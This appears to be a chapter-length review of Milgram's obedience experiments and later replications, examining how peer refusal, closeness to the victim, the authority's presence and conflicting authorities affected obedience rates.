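In Milgram's condition, 26 of the 33 men who went past 150 volts continued to 450. If Burger's participants had continued at the same rate, about 22 of the 40 would have reached 450 volts. That estimate assumes that people in 2006, carefully screened and repeatedly told they could leave, would have reacted to the later screams as Milgram's participants did.

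In the other condition, 30 participants each watched a confederate begin as the teacher, give the first few shocks, become hesitant and refuse to go on after 90 volts. The experimenter then asked the participant to take over. Nineteen of the 30 (63 percent) were ready to continue past 150 volts, only a slightly smaller share than in the base condition.

Burger had expected the refusing peer to have a much larger effect. He reasoned that participants torn between the experimenter and the learner would eagerly accept even one example as a sign that refusing was appropriate. He took the result as evidence of how strongly the situation pushes people to obey. Miller objected that one could have credited the power of the situation just as well if the peer had made a difference.

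Miller thought it more likely that the peer's refusal was too weak an example. Burger used one peer where Milgram had used two, and the refusal was less dramatic. Participants may see a single refuser as unusually sensitive, while a second makes refusing look normal. Burger remarked that the norm would be clear if participants saw ten out of ten people refuse, but Miller thought fewer would be enough.

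The timing of the refusal probably mattered too. Burger placed it before the participant had given any shocks because he thought this would make it easier to quit early. But by 90 volts the learner had only grunted a few times and, before the shocks began, mentioned a slight heart condition. He had not protested or asked to leave, so the peer could not say, as Teacher 1 had, that the victim wanted to stop. By the time the learner demanded his release, the participant had already disregarded the peer's example and given several shocks. Burger's peer left before most participants had a strong reason to stop, whereas Milgram's refusing teachers left when many already wanted to. Miller suggested that the procedure may not have created enough moral conflict to make people look for a way out, and the screening may have made this worse by removing those who would have been most upset.

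Burger ended the session at 150 volts, which could also have hidden an effect. Five of the six remarks that Milgram quotes came from participants who stopped after 165 volts or later, and Burger would have counted those participants as ready to continue. In Milgram's condition, the second teacher had not yet left at 150 volts. A peer's refusal may take time to have an effect, as the participant continues with the shocks and grows more uncomfortable, and Burger's procedure left no time for this.

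Burger's results do not rule out a sizeable effect even at 150 volts, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between his two conditions runs from a 16-point rise in obedience to a 29-point fall. His study is therefore weak evidence against the influence of refusing peers in general. It does suggest that one person quitting early, before the victim has asked for anything, is not enough to make most people quit too.

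### Refusing peers in Germany and the Netherlands

Two studies outside the United States found larger effects. David Mantell published the earlier one, *The Potential for Violence in Germany*, in 1971. In his standard condition in West Germany, 85 percent of participants obeyed fully, according to Blass. That is at least 20 points above most of Milgram's comparable conditions. In another condition, the participant first saw someone else refuse, and obedience fell to about half. But the person who refused also questioned the experimenter's standing, so some participants may have stopped because they no longer regarded the experimenter as a proper authority.

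Mantell's result suggests that one peer's refusal can sometimes be enough to make participants more likely to refuse. Like Burger, he used a single refusing peer, but his participants could continue to the highest shock, which gave the peer's example more time to take effect.

Meeus and Raaijmakers came closer to Milgram's design in a version of their job-applicant experiment in which two peers rebelled. Fewer than one in five participants made all the disparaging remarks, compared with almost 92 percent without the peers. Miller cites this work, together with Asch's and Milgram's, as evidence that seeing others defy social pressure has a powerful effect. The Dutch experiments involved no shocks or screams, only harm to the applicant's job chances, so the effect of two refusing peers does not seem to depend on the victim being in physical pain.

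## Closeness to the person being harmed

In his first four conditions, Milgram kept the experimenter and his orders the same and brought the learner closer step by step. The number of participants who went to 450 volts fell from 26 of 40 to 12. Writers usually attribute this drop to proximity, but the word covers four things: how far away the victim is, what the participant sees and hears of him, how directly the participant causes the harm, and whether the two already know each other. Two later conditions, one of which Milgram never published, changed the last two of these while the learner stayed in the next room.

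| Condition | Where the learner is | What the participant perceives | What the participant does | Tie to the learner | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Next room | Pounding at 300 and 315 volts | Presses the switches | Stranger | 26 of 40 |
| Baseline | Next room | His voice | Presses the switches | Stranger | 25 of 40 |
| Proximity | Same room | His voice and the sight of him | Presses the switches | Stranger | 16 of 40 |
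| Touch | Same room, within reach | His voice, sight and touch | Presses the switches and, after 150 volts, forces his hand onto the plate | Stranger | 12 of 40 |
| Non-trigger | Next room | His voice | Reads the word pairs while a confederate presses the switches | Stranger | 37 of 40 |
| Intimate relationships | Next room | His voice | Presses the switches | Friend or relative | 3 of 20 |

These experiments never varied distance alone. Whenever the learner was closer, the participant could also see more of him, and in the touch condition the participant had to do more to him.

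### Four steps towards the learner

Letting participants hear the learner's voice led to only one more refusal, though some people now stopped at 150 volts instead of 300 or later. Participants in the remote condition also heard the learner pounding, so this comparison doesn't show that sound makes no difference. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes the pilots that preceded the remote condition. In November 1960, Milgram's students ran a version in which the participant could see the learner through a translucent screen, and 60 percent went to the end. Milgram noticed that some participants looked away from the learner and then gave him another shock. He suspected that a solid wall would make this easier. In July 1961 he tried one in the silent pilot, and nearly everyone went to the end. The first official condition began a few days later with the pounding added,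 and 65 percent went to the end.

Two bouts of pounding seem to have had most of the effect that sound could have on refusal. The pounding suggested that the man was suffering and wanted to stop, and participants may have learned little more from the screams in the baseline. The effect of the wall itself is harder to judge because, after the students' pilot, Milgram also built a more convincing shock generator and hired better actors.

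The largest drop in obedience came when the learner moved into the participant's room. Nine fewer people finished than in the baseline, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1 to 44 percentage points. Milgram wrote that the learner was now continuously visible, but Haslam and colleagues place him close behind the participant, who would have had to turn away from the generator to see him. The professor of Old Testament who refused after 150 volts had moved his chair so that he could watch, but other participants may have seen little of the learner.

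In the touch condition, anyone who continued past 150 volts had to hold down the hand of a man who was begging him to stop. Only four fewer participants finished than in the proximity condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from a 31-point fall to an 11-point rise). Bruno Batta, a 37-year-old welder, held the learner's hand down with no visible emotion. When the learner stopped answering at 330 volts, Batta told him, "You better answer and get it over with." Afterwards he called the learner stubborn and gave most of the responsibility to the experimenter, because he had been following orders for pay.

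Milgram ran his conditions one after another, so a change in the volunteers or in the acting could explain part of any difference between them. In a 2024 study, Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists at SWPS University in Poland, avoided this problem by assigning 160 men and women at random to four seating arrangements. They ended the session at the tenth switch, 150 volts. According to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), 57 of the 80 participants who had the learner in the room pressed all ten switches, compared with 70 of the 80 who did not. (The article's two breakdowns of the participants differ by one person, too little to matter here.) The interval for this difference, 4 to 29 percentage points, excludes zero by a wider margin than Milgram's does. The study is the best evidence that a victim's presence in the room raises refusal, though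 it does not show which part of his presence matters.

Slater and colleagues asked participants to give shocks to a computer-generated learner who showed distress but could not suffer. Of the 34 participants, 23 saw and heard her (Navarick counts 24), and 11 communicated with her only through text. Everyone in the text group gave all 20 shocks, while six of those who saw and heard her stopped early. This result is only suggestive, because if seeing and hearing her had made no difference, there would still have been about a 1 in 13 chance that all six came from the larger group. But none of the six can have stopped to prevent an injury, because the learner was not a real person. Seeing and hearing distress may be unpleasant enough to make some people quit, even when they know it is not real.

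### What closeness might do

The first explanation Milgram listed was empathy. A participant in the remote condition knows that he is causing pain but does not feel it. Milgram compared him to a bombardier who can suppose that his bombs will kill people but is not moved by the thought. If this is right, more vivid signs of suffering should produce more refusal. The move into the same room fits that prediction, and the virtual learner fits it weakly. The change from pounding to screaming made the suffering far more vivid, but its result does not fit. Perhaps people are still less moved by loud suffering behind a wall than by suffering beside them.

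Milgram's second explanation was that a wall lets the participant put the learner out of his mind, because he hears cries only now and then and can concentrate on the word pairs and the switches in between. One participant said he had begun to forget that there was a man out there, "even though you can hear him". On this account, a person in the room is harder to ignore than a voice. The pilot participants who turned their heads away from the screen also seem to have been trying to ignore the learner. One of them said he had not wanted to see the consequences of what he had done. But they kept giving shocks, so looking away may have allowed them to obey.

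People may also find it harder to harm someone who can see them do it. Milgram suggested that a blindfold makes an execution less stressful for the firing squad as well as for the prisoner. The relevant comparison is again between the baseline and the proximity condition, where the learner could watch the participant for the first time. If the learner sat behind the participant, as Haslam and colleagues describe, being watched may have mattered more than seeing the learner. A one-way mirror that let only one of the two men see the other would separate these explanations, but none of Milgram's official conditions used one for this purpose.

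The wall between the participant and the learner also keeps the participant and the experimenter together and leaves the learner alone. Milgram thought this drew the participant and the experimenter into a kind of group. When the learner is in the room, the participant has an ally who wants the session to end. Dolinski and Grzyb similarly argue that the participant has to let down either the learner or the experimenter, who has paid him and hopes for good data, and that he tends to spare whichever of them is nearer.

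Milgram also suggested that life may teach people not to attack anyone close enough to hit back, but none of his comparisons tests this. In the baseline, a participant presses a switch in one room and hears a cry from another. Milgram thought that the act and its effect feel more like a single event when both happen in front of the participant, and most of all when he is holding the victim's hand. The small difference between the proximity and touch conditions is weak support for this. Russell goes further and argues that the generator itself was the most powerful influence in the experiments, because it turned a light press on a switch into a severe injury. He asks readers to imagine a version in which participants had to beat the learner unconscious with a fist or a baton. Most people would surely expect far more refusals in that version, but that prediction may be no more reliable than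 the one most people made about the original, where they also expected far more refusals than there were.

### When someone else presses the switch

Better evidence that direct involvement matters comes from reducing the participant's role. In the non-trigger condition, where participants only read out the word pairs, 37 of 40 finished, compared with 25 of 40 in the baseline, a rise of 30 percentage points (interval 13 to 47).

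The learner was no farther away and no quieter than in the baseline, so distance and sound cannot explain the result. The participant did have an obedient colleague beside him, but this probably accounts for only part of the rise, since 29 of 40 finished in the condition where two peers urged the participant to obey, compared with 37 here. Refusing would also have achieved less. Quitting in the baseline stops the shocks because nobody else is there to give them, but in the non-trigger condition the experimenter can hand the word list to the man at the switches. Some of the 37 may have thought that leaving would do nothing for the learner.

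Milgram concluded from this condition that a competent manager of a destructive bureaucracy can assign the violence to the few people callous enough to do it and give everyone else supporting work that causes them little strain.

Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann examined another supporting role in an Australian experiment published in 1974. They divided the participant's job between a transmitter, who passed on the experimenter's order to give a shock, and an executant, who administered the shock. Participants took one role and a confederate took the other. Fifty-four percent of the transmitters continued to the end, compared with 28 percent of the executants. The gap appeared among both men (68 and 40 percent) and women (40 and 16 percent). The overall gap of 26 points is close to the 30-point gap between Milgram's non-trigger condition and his baseline, although far fewer people obeyed in the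 Australian experiment. But the executants received their orders through the transmitter, while the transmitters heard them directly from the experimenter, so some of the gap may come from who gave the order rather than who pressed the switch.

Meeus and Raaijmakers designed their job-applicant experiment to study a more modern kind of violence, committed through administrative procedures. The applicant had to pass a test to get a job, and the participant's disparaging remarks upset him until he made too many mistakes and failed. Participants who made all the remarks therefore kept him from getting the job. With the experimenter present, 22 of 24 participants made them all.

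This obedience rate is well above the 25 of 40 in Milgram's baseline, even though the participants spoke the hurtful words themselves and heard the applicant's distress. They may have found the main harm easier to disown because it came later, through a test result. Losing a job is also a milder harm than the one Milgram's learner seemed to suffer, and the experiment cannot show how much of the difference is due to that.

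### A friend or relative in the chair

In the spring of 1962, towards the end of the series, Milgram had volunteers come to the laboratory with someone they knew, and one became the teacher and the other the learner. *The Milgram Experiment No One (in philosophy) is Talking About* (2022) reports that they had known each other for at least two years. The learners included a neighbour and a friend from work, and three were relatives of the teacher: a son, a brother-in-law and a nephew. Once the learner was out of the teacher's sight, the researchers told him the experiment's real purpose and quickly taught him how to react to the shocks.

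Only three of the 20 participants went to 450 volts, and none of those three was shocking a relative. In the Bridgeport condition, which Milgram ran with strangers in the same months, 19 of 40 did. The interval for the difference is wide, from 10 to 55 percentage points, but even 10 points would be a noticeable effect. The experimenter had also become more insistent by then, which should have worked against refusal. Russell reports that the experimenter ended early sessions promptly after the fourth prod, but in the women condition, late in the series, told one participant 26 times to continue.

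Most participants did not refuse at once. One father went to 165 volts with his son in the chair, according to Experimental History's *The secret shock study*, which draws on the psychologist Gina Perry's book about the experiments. Another participant became so determined to get through the locked door to his friend that the experimenter hurriedly ended the session.

One man told the experimenter that he did not believe in the shocks. The experimenter replied that in that case he might as well continue and finish. The man refused, saying, "I can't take that chance." He thought the shocks were probably fake, but he could not see through the wall, and a mistake would have injured his friend. Russell argues from cases like this that participants did not have to be sure the shocks were real for the experiment to work, because anyone in doubt still had to decide whether to risk harming the learner.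 If he is right, a tie to the victim has its effect partly by making the same doubt less acceptable as an excuse. (Whether an AI model acts differently when testers tell it that its target is real comes up later.)

Affection is the obvious explanation for the low obedience, but other differences between a friend and a stranger may also have contributed. The participant would have to face his friend after the session and for years to come. He might know about his friend's health or recognise real fear in his voice, and if he had invited him, he was responsible for his friend being there. The learners were also amateurs with a few minutes' training, whereas the baseline used a tape recording. Poor acting would probably have made participants more suspicious and therefore more willing to continue, so it is unlikely to explain the refusals.

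In his notes, Milgram called the result "as powerful a demonstration of disobedience than can be found". He mentioned an experiment on personal relationships in a 1965 article and promised to describe it elsewhere, but he left it out of his 1974 book. Russell thinks Milgram was afraid of how his critics would react. The psychologist Diana Baumrind had attacked the ethics of the remote condition in 1964, and the relationships experiment could have damaged friendships and families. After one participant had gone to 450 volts, Milgram proposed that they tell the friend that the participant had known all along that the shocks were not real. This shows that he was aware of the problem, though it does not prove that this was why he left the condition out.

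The omission also affected philosophy. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris have used Milgram's results to argue that small details of a situation govern behaviour and that people lack the stable character traits most of us believe in. *The Milgram Experiment No One (in philosophy) is Talking About* answers that friendship is such a trait, and that it held up here under heavy pressure. The reply is fair but limited, because the same men would presumably have obeyed about as often as anyone else if a stranger had been in the chair.

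### Weaker ties

People ordered to harm someone are rarely friends of the victim, so it matters whether a weaker connection has any effect. In a partial replication in Poland, published in 2017, Dolinski, Grzyb and colleagues gave half of their 80 participants a woman as the learner and the other half a man. Seventy-two participants pressed all ten switches. Of the eight who refused, six had a woman as the learner and two had a man. The researchers rightly declined to draw strong conclusions from so few refusals.

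In Holistic News' *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, Grzyb describes 15 variations that he and Dolinski ran with about 700 people over nearly a decade. He reports that the most effective way they found to reduce obedience was to create a sense of unity between the teacher and the learner, who were strangers, by having both fill out a questionnaire of eight statements.

*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* tested whether a tie formed by working with the learner raises refusal. Grzyb and Dolinski reasoned that Milgram's "teacher" only tested the learner and punished his mistakes, so he had no reason to feel partly responsible for them. They had 40 participants teach the learner the material before testing him, while another 40 only tested him. Nine of those who had taught refused to press all ten switches, compared with four of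 those who had not. The interval for the difference runs from a fall in refusal of 3 percentage points to a rise of 28, so the difference could be due to chance. But the participants who had taught also needed significantly more prods to keep going, which suggests that they were more reluctant, even though most of them still obeyed.

The procedure may have hidden a larger effect. To reduce stress, the researchers removed the learner's demand to be released. Participants who refuse usually do so at that demand, when having worked with the learner might have had the most influence.

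## Authority that is absent, distant or gives no direct order

Milgram also varied the experimenter's role. In the baseline condition, the experimenter watched the participant, told him to keep raising the shocks, and seemed entitled to do so because he was running a study at Yale. These features, called surveillance, directiveness and legitimacy here, can vary independently, but textbooks often merge them. Haslam and colleagues surveyed ten social psychology textbooks and found that few mentioned how much obedience depended on direct orders. The textbooks gave far more attention to two conditions that seem to concern legitimacy, one in which a peer called for the shocks and one set in a rundown office. Milgram's results suggest that legitimacy mattered less than surveillance or directiveness.

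| Condition | Experimenter in the room | Who called for stronger shocks | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary trouble | Yes | The experimenter | 26 of 40 |
| Bridgeport | Yes | The experimenter, for an unknown firm | 19 of 40 |
| No experimenter | No | The experimenter, by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Authority from afar | No | The experimenter, in a recording | 15 of 40 |
| Carte blanche | Yes | Nobody | 1 of 40 |
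| Group choice | Yes | Two peers | 7 of 40 |
| Teacher in charge | No | A peer whom the experimenter had put in charge | 11 of 20 |
| Peer authority | No | A peer with an idea of his own | 4 of 20 |

### When the experimenter left

In the no experimenter condition, where the orders came by telephone, nine of 40 participants went to 450 volts. Milgram compared this with the coronary trouble condition, where the experimenter sat a few feet away and 26 of 40 went to 450 volts. The drop is 42.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 23 to 62). If the fairer comparison is the different actors condition, where 20 of 40 went to 450 volts, the drop is 27.5 points (interval 7 to 48).

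When the experimenter left the room, he could no longer see which switch the participant pressed, and the participant no longer had to refuse him to his face. Milgram thought that refusing face to face was a large part of the difficulty. He argued that defying an authority in person feels like a serious breach of manners, and suggested that doubtful readers try greeting a professor they revere by his first name. The experimenter's absence also limited his prods, because an experimenter on the telephone hears of hesitation only when the two men are talking, while one in the room can answer every sign of it.

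In some further sessions, the experimenter came back shortly after the participant had refused orders given by telephone. He could often get the participant to resume, though Milgram gives no figures. Since these participants had already refused the orders once, the experimenter's presence must have had an effect that the orders alone did not.

The authority from afar condition, which Milgram left out of his book, replaced live orders with recorded ones. The experimenter again left a telephone number, and 15 of 40 participants finished. That was six more than in the telephone condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from a 5-point fall in obedience to a 35-point rise). If obedience fell in the telephone condition mainly because the experimenter was slower to answer objections, one would expect it to be even lower with a recording, which cannot answer them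 at all. Across the two conditions, 24 of 80 participants finished when the experimenter was out of the building or at least out of sight.

Pasqual Gino, a 43-year-old water inspector, was one of the nine who continued to the end in the telephone condition. He called the experimenter after 150 volts to report that the learner wanted to get out, again at 300 volts, and again after 330, when he could no longer hear anything from the next room. Each time the experimenter told him to continue, and he did. Afterwards he said that he had been nervous because the experimenter was not there. Being alone, he felt responsible for what happened to the learner, whereas an experimenter in the room would have decided whether to stop. Months later he told a discussion group that he had believed the learner was dead. The experimenter's absence seems to have made Gino feel more responsible without making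 him refuse.

Milgram distinguished willing obedience to a legitimate authority from obedience at gunpoint, which ends when the gunman leaves. He argued that people who obey willingly keep obeying mainly because of their own sense of commitment. Gino fits that description. But obedience fell by about two-thirds when the experimenter left the room, so for many participants that commitment evidently depended on his presence.

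The job-applicant experiment by Meeus and Raaijmakers gave a similar result without electric shocks. About eight of 22 participants made all the disparaging remarks when the experimenter was absent, compared with 22 of 24 when he was present. The drop of 55 percentage points (interval 32 to 78) is at least as large as Milgram's, even though obedience with the experimenter present was much higher in the Dutch experiment.

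### Pretending to obey

Several participants in the telephone condition secretly gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had ordered. Milgram had not seen this when the experimenter was in the room, and thought these participants found it easier than openly defying the experimenter.

When the experimenter was watching, participants who covertly disobeyed did so in weaker ways. Participants normally held a switch down for about half a second, but some held it for only a tenth as long and said in the interview that they had "asserted their humanity" by doing so. Others, including Elinor Rosenblum, stressed the right answer, not knowing that the learner's answers were fixed in advance.

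Two later studies found the same kind of prompting. One, *The prescriptive power of the television host* (Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé, 2012), turned the experiment into a French game show, described below. Seventeen percent of its participants used a tone of voice that made the right answer obvious. They began doing this at 180 volts and did it most often at 220.

Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, measured the emphasis directly. Forty male students tested a computer-generated learner who sat facing them, while a real experimenter supervised. The researchers recorded how loudly each student read the correct word compared with the other words. Because the correct word appeared in capital letters, which might make people stress it, another 20 students read the same lists with no learner present. Students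 who had a learner to punish stressed the correct word more, which the researchers took as an attempt to help him avoid shocks. That is plausible, but people may also speak more expressively to any listener, whether or not he is in danger. A learner who received no shocks would have made a better comparison.

Whether any of this counts as refusal depends on what refusal is meant to achieve. A participant who keeps to 15 volts has, as far as he knows, protected the learner as well as someone who walks out. He has also ruined the experimenter's data. In some real organisations, where open refusal is punished, this may be the only protection a subordinate can offer. But the experimenter doesn't know that anyone objects, so he has no reason to reconsider the study, and the next learner is no safer. The protection also lasts only as long as nobody checks, because the participant has never openly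 refused.

Milgram's scoring does not separate such behaviour from open refusal. The 31 participants who did not finish would include both those who told the experimenter they were quitting and anyone who secretly stayed at 15 volts. Milgram says only that there were "several" of the latter. Compliance fell sharply when the experimenter left, but fewer than 31 participants must have openly refused.

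When the experimenter left the room, participants could more easily refuse openly, but they could also more easily resist without refusing. These effects partly worked against each other. A supervisor who wants to hear objections would have to make open refusal easier without relying on covert resistance, and Milgram's telephone condition doesn't show how to do that.

### When nobody ordered an increase

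In the carte blanche condition, the experimenter stayed in the room but let the participant choose the shock for each wrong answer. The experimenter made clear that any level was acceptable, including the highest, and that the participant could mix levels. Everything else followed the coronary trouble condition. The learner's protests depended on the strength of the shock. He began to grunt at the fifth switch (75 volts) and to protest vehemently at the tenth (150 volts).

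Each participant gave 30 shocks. The average level was 3.6 on the 30-switch board, or about 54 volts, which is below the level at which the learner first made a sound. Of the 40 participants, 28 never went past the level of the first grunt, and three of those used only the lowest switch. Ten more went higher, but not past the level of the first vehement protest. Of the remaining two, one went as high as 375 volts and the other used the 450-volt switch.

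Milgram let participants choose the shock level themselves to test the idea that people have aggressive impulses that the experiment merely allowed them to act on. If that were true, these participants should have hurt the learner, but almost none did. The men who went to 450 volts in other conditions were therefore doing something they would not have chosen to do, so the explanation has to involve the orders.

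Participants in the carte blanche condition did not refuse anything, although the result is often listed among those showing low obedience. They had permission to use low shocks, used them, and finished the session on good terms with the experimenter. The condition shows how much harm people do when nobody asks for it, but it cannot show how they would resist someone who asked.

Participants who chose their own shock levels had neither the experimenter's prods nor the rule that every mistake called for the next switch. Milgram did not test the rule without the prods, by having the experimenter explain the 15-volt steps and then accept whatever the participant did. The closest version used recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 participants reached the last switch, but the experimenter was also absent.

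In the group choice condition, two peers put some pressure on the participant, but the experimenter did not order the increases. The obedience rate was 55 points lower (interval 37 to 73) than that in the group pressure to obey condition, where the experimenter did order them. The lack of orders cannot explain all of that difference, because the lowest proposal counted, which gave each participant a veto he could use without arguing with anyone. Both free-choice conditions gave participants an easy way to spare the learner, much as Ross's button would have given them an easy way to leave.

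### A peer in the experimenter's place

In two conditions, the experimenter left and a confederate posing as an ordinary volunteer called for the shocks. In the peer authority condition, the confederate sat at the experimenter's desk to record times from a clock. The experimenter explained the procedure but never said which shock levels to use. A rigged telephone call then called the experimenter away. Before leaving, he told the two men to go on until the learner knew all the word pairs. The confederate then said it would be a good system to go up one step for every mistake, and he kept insisting on it.

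Sixteen of the 20 participants refused to follow the confederate to the end. He then offered to give the shocks himself and took over the generator, while the participant was supposed to record how long they lasted. Virtually all 16 protested, and five tried to unplug the generator or restrained the confederate. One large man lifted him out of his chair, threw him into a corner of the laboratory and kept him there until he promised to stop. Participants who defied the experimenter in other conditions stayed polite and were often deferential to him.

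Milgram concluded that the same demand loses its force when it comes from someone without authority. He also admitted that the experimenter's exit was awkward and made the situation less believable, and he noted that most of those who refused assumed they were doing what the experimenter would have wanted. Their refusal is a strange case of disobedience because the experimenter had asked them to teach the learner the word pairs without naming any voltages, so they could reject the confederate's system and still regard themselves as loyal to the study.

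In the teacher in charge condition, which is also missing from Milgram's book, the experimenter was called away after giving the confederate authority to choose the shock levels. With only the confederate in the room to direct them, 11 of 20 participants went to 450 volts. That rate is 33 percentage points higher (interval 7 to 58) than when the experimenter gave orders by telephone.

Only four participants obeyed the first peer, while 11 obeyed the second. The interval for the difference is wide, at 7 to 63 points, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Haslam and colleagues attribute the difference to how directive the peers were. They classify the peer authority condition as one without explicit direction, because the first peer only suggested levels and the experimenter had left the choice to the participant. On their account, the first peer's low standing does not explain why he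 was ineffective, because the second peer's standing was no higher.

That classification is open to question. By Milgram's description, the first peer insisted on his system throughout and kept up "a continuous barrage of persuasive argument", which is very directive. But he lacked the right to direct, which the experimenter had given only to the second peer. If this reading is correct, legitimacy does matter, in the narrow sense of being the person the organisation has put in charge.

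Neither reading supports the popular claim that prestige made people obey. The second peer had no qualifications, title or grey coat, and more than half of the participants followed him to the last switch. Milgram also left prestige out of his definition of an authority, which was whoever people take to be in control of a situation, and he gave a theatre usher as his example.

### A rundown office

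Several of Milgram's participants said Yale's name had given them confidence in the study, and many said they would not have shocked the learner anywhere else. To test this, Milgram moved the equipment to Bridgeport, an industrial city near New Haven. He rented three sparsely furnished rooms in a downtown commercial building and invented an organisation called Research Associates of Bridgeport. When participants asked who was behind it, the staff told them only that it was a private firm doing research for industry. The pay and the mix of ages and occupations stayed the same.

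Some participants were suspicious. One man wrote afterwards that he had looked at the bare walls during the session and wondered whether the people running it were legitimate. He thought he should have checked with the police or the Better Business Bureau before coming.

Nineteen of 40 participants went to 450 volts, compared with 26 in the coronary trouble condition, which used the same script at Yale. That is a drop of 18 percentage points, with an interval from a 4-point rise to a 39-point fall. The total was only one lower than the 20 in the different actors condition. Yale's reputation may therefore have had a moderate effect, but the participants who said they would have refused elsewhere were mostly wrong about how people like them would behave. The setting also had no detectable effect in the pooled analysis by Haslam and colleagues.

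The Bridgeport experiment removed the university's reputation but kept most of the appearance of a laboratory. Milgram compared his participants to customers who deposit money in a seedy-looking bank without much worry because it is still a bank. He suspected that obedience might disappear altogether if more of the institution were stripped away, but he never tested this.

### A television host gives the orders

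Beauvois and colleagues replaced the scientific setting with a television game show, staged in a real Paris studio with a professional crew and a live audience of about 100. The host, a weather presenter on French national television, had no special knowledge of electric shocks, and participants had no reason to think she did.

A polling company recruited 80 adults from the Paris area, and the researchers excluded four who knew about Milgram. The other 76 each received 40 euros and were told that there was no prize because this was a pilot. The participant asked a hidden contestant 27 questions and pulled a lever to punish each of his 24 wrong answers with shocks that rose from 20 to 460 volts. The contestant, an actor, grunted, screamed, begged to stop and finally went silent. The host had four prods like Milgram's. For a fifth, she asked the audience what it thought, and the audience urged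 the participant to continue.

| Condition | What was different | Went to 460 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 26 of 32 |
| Social support | At 120 volts, a production assistant ran on stage and asked for the game to be stopped | 14 of 19 |
| Broadcast | The producer said that the pilot would be shown on television | 13 of 18 |
| Host withdrawal | At 80 volts, the host told the players to continue on their own and left | 2 of 7 |

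The assistant's protest had little or no effect, unlike the refusals of the two teachers in Milgram's experiment. But the assistant was not in the participant's position and did not refuse to do anything. Participants saw the host brush aside the assistant's objection that the game was immoral and carry on with the show, whereas Milgram's participants saw two people refuse successfully.

The researchers added the host withdrawal condition to their original plan when they noticed that the assistant was not producing disobedience, and ran it with the few participants they had left. Two of the seven obeyed, a sample so small that the interval for the true obedience rate runs from about 4 to 71 percent. But the drop from the standard condition is larger than chance would easily produce, and it matches what happened when Milgram's experimenter left.

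It also adds to Milgram's result because the cameras and the audience stayed when the host walked off, so a hundred people were still watching the participants. If being watched were enough to keep people obedient, they should have continued. The audience also added little pressure in the other conditions, where sixteen participants resisted long enough to hear the fifth prod and only one of them gave in and finished. Beauvois and colleagues conclude that obedience depended on how near the person with the right to give orders was, which fits these details better than surveillance in general does.

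After the show, participants divided 100 points of responsibility among the people involved. Those who had obeyed gave 43 points on average to the producer, who was not on stage, and 25 to themselves. Those who had refused gave the producer 31 and themselves 40. Because they gave these ratings afterward, participants may have been justifying what they had done rather than reporting why they did it.

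### Telephoned orders in a hospital

A telephoned order can also be highly effective. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger call nurses on real hospital wards. He introduced himself as a doctor and told each nurse to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug, which was actually a harmless placebo. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses started to comply before the researchers stopped them. Other nurses had read a description of the situation in a questionnaire. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, neither they nor several of the investigators had expected many nurses to comply.

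Most of the nurses obeyed a caller who was out of sight and whose identity nobody had confirmed, whereas obedience fell when Milgram's experimenter gave orders by telephone. But the nurses had far less reason to resist, because no patient was screaming and the order asked for a single routine act. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that only about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had no conflict to resolve. Those who had noticed assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. An authority may need to be present mainly when the person given the order already wants to disobey.

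In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated Hofling's study but used Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues before acting. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. Both changes might make a nurse more likely to object, so the study is better read as a test of a different condition than as a failed repetition, though Simply Psychology takes the contrast as a sign that Hofling's finding is unreliable.

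Because the nurses knew the drug, they could justify a refusal to the doctor by explaining what an overdose would do to the patient. Talking to colleagues may have let them check that reason, or shown them that others would refuse too. Rank and Jacobson changed both conditions at once, so their result cannot show which mattered more.

Karen Dontz, a part-time nurse in Milgram's women condition, gave every shock up to 450 volts. In the interview, she explained that a nurse who doubts a dose may ask the doctor up to three times whether he really wants it, and can then go to a supervisor. She had questioned a dose about once in six years. She said she knew her rights in the hospital, but "here, I didn't know".

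## Authorities who contradict each other

Dontz could have consulted a supervisor in her hospital, a second authority able to overrule the doctor. Milgram's participants normally had only the experimenter. In the good/bad experimenter condition, Milgram gave 20 participants two experimenters, who agreed until 150 volts and then gave opposite orders. According to his book, none of the 20 went on to 450 volts.

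### Two experimenters at one desk

Milgram made the two experimenters as equal as he could, though one had a slightly softer manner. They wore the same grey coats, were about the same age and height, took turns reading the instructions, and sat behind the same table, where both seemed to be recording the answers. The same accountant played the learner as in the baseline.

After the 150-volt shock, one experimenter said that the learner was in pain and that they would have to stop. The other told the participant to go on, using the usual prods, including the claim that there was no other choice. Instead of arguing with each other, both addressed the participant, who therefore had incompatible orders from two men of the same rank.

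Of the 20 participants, one quit before the experimenters disagreed, 18 stopped as soon as the disagreement began, and the last gave one more shock before stopping. In the baseline, where no experimenter took the learner's side, only five of 40 stopped at 150 volts, so the learner's protest can explain only a few of the 18.

Some participants tried repeatedly to work out which experimenter was in charge. One said he wished the two would make up their minds, and asked, "Which one is it?" Milgram thought people find it uncomfortable not to know who the boss is. The softer experimenter had already given these participants permission to stop, so their questions suggest that they wanted an order to follow, not just permission.

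The questions may also have been a way of stalling. *The Obedience Experiments*, a chapter on Milgram's work and its critics, examines what participants' remarks achieved in the argument with the experimenter, without guessing at their state of mind. For example, the professor of Old Testament said he was now taking orders from the learner, and saying so helped him get out of the experiment, whether or not it was true. Similarly, a participant who asks two experimenters to settle their dispute delays the next shock without saying that he objects to it.

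### None of 20, or four

The result in Milgram's archive differs from the one in his book. Haslam and colleagues, who checked the obedience rates against his handwritten data sheets, report that the condition had two parts. Part A ended at 150 volts, and in part B, 4 of the 20 participants went to 450 volts. The session must have resumed in some form after the disagreement, but they do not explain how Milgram staged this.

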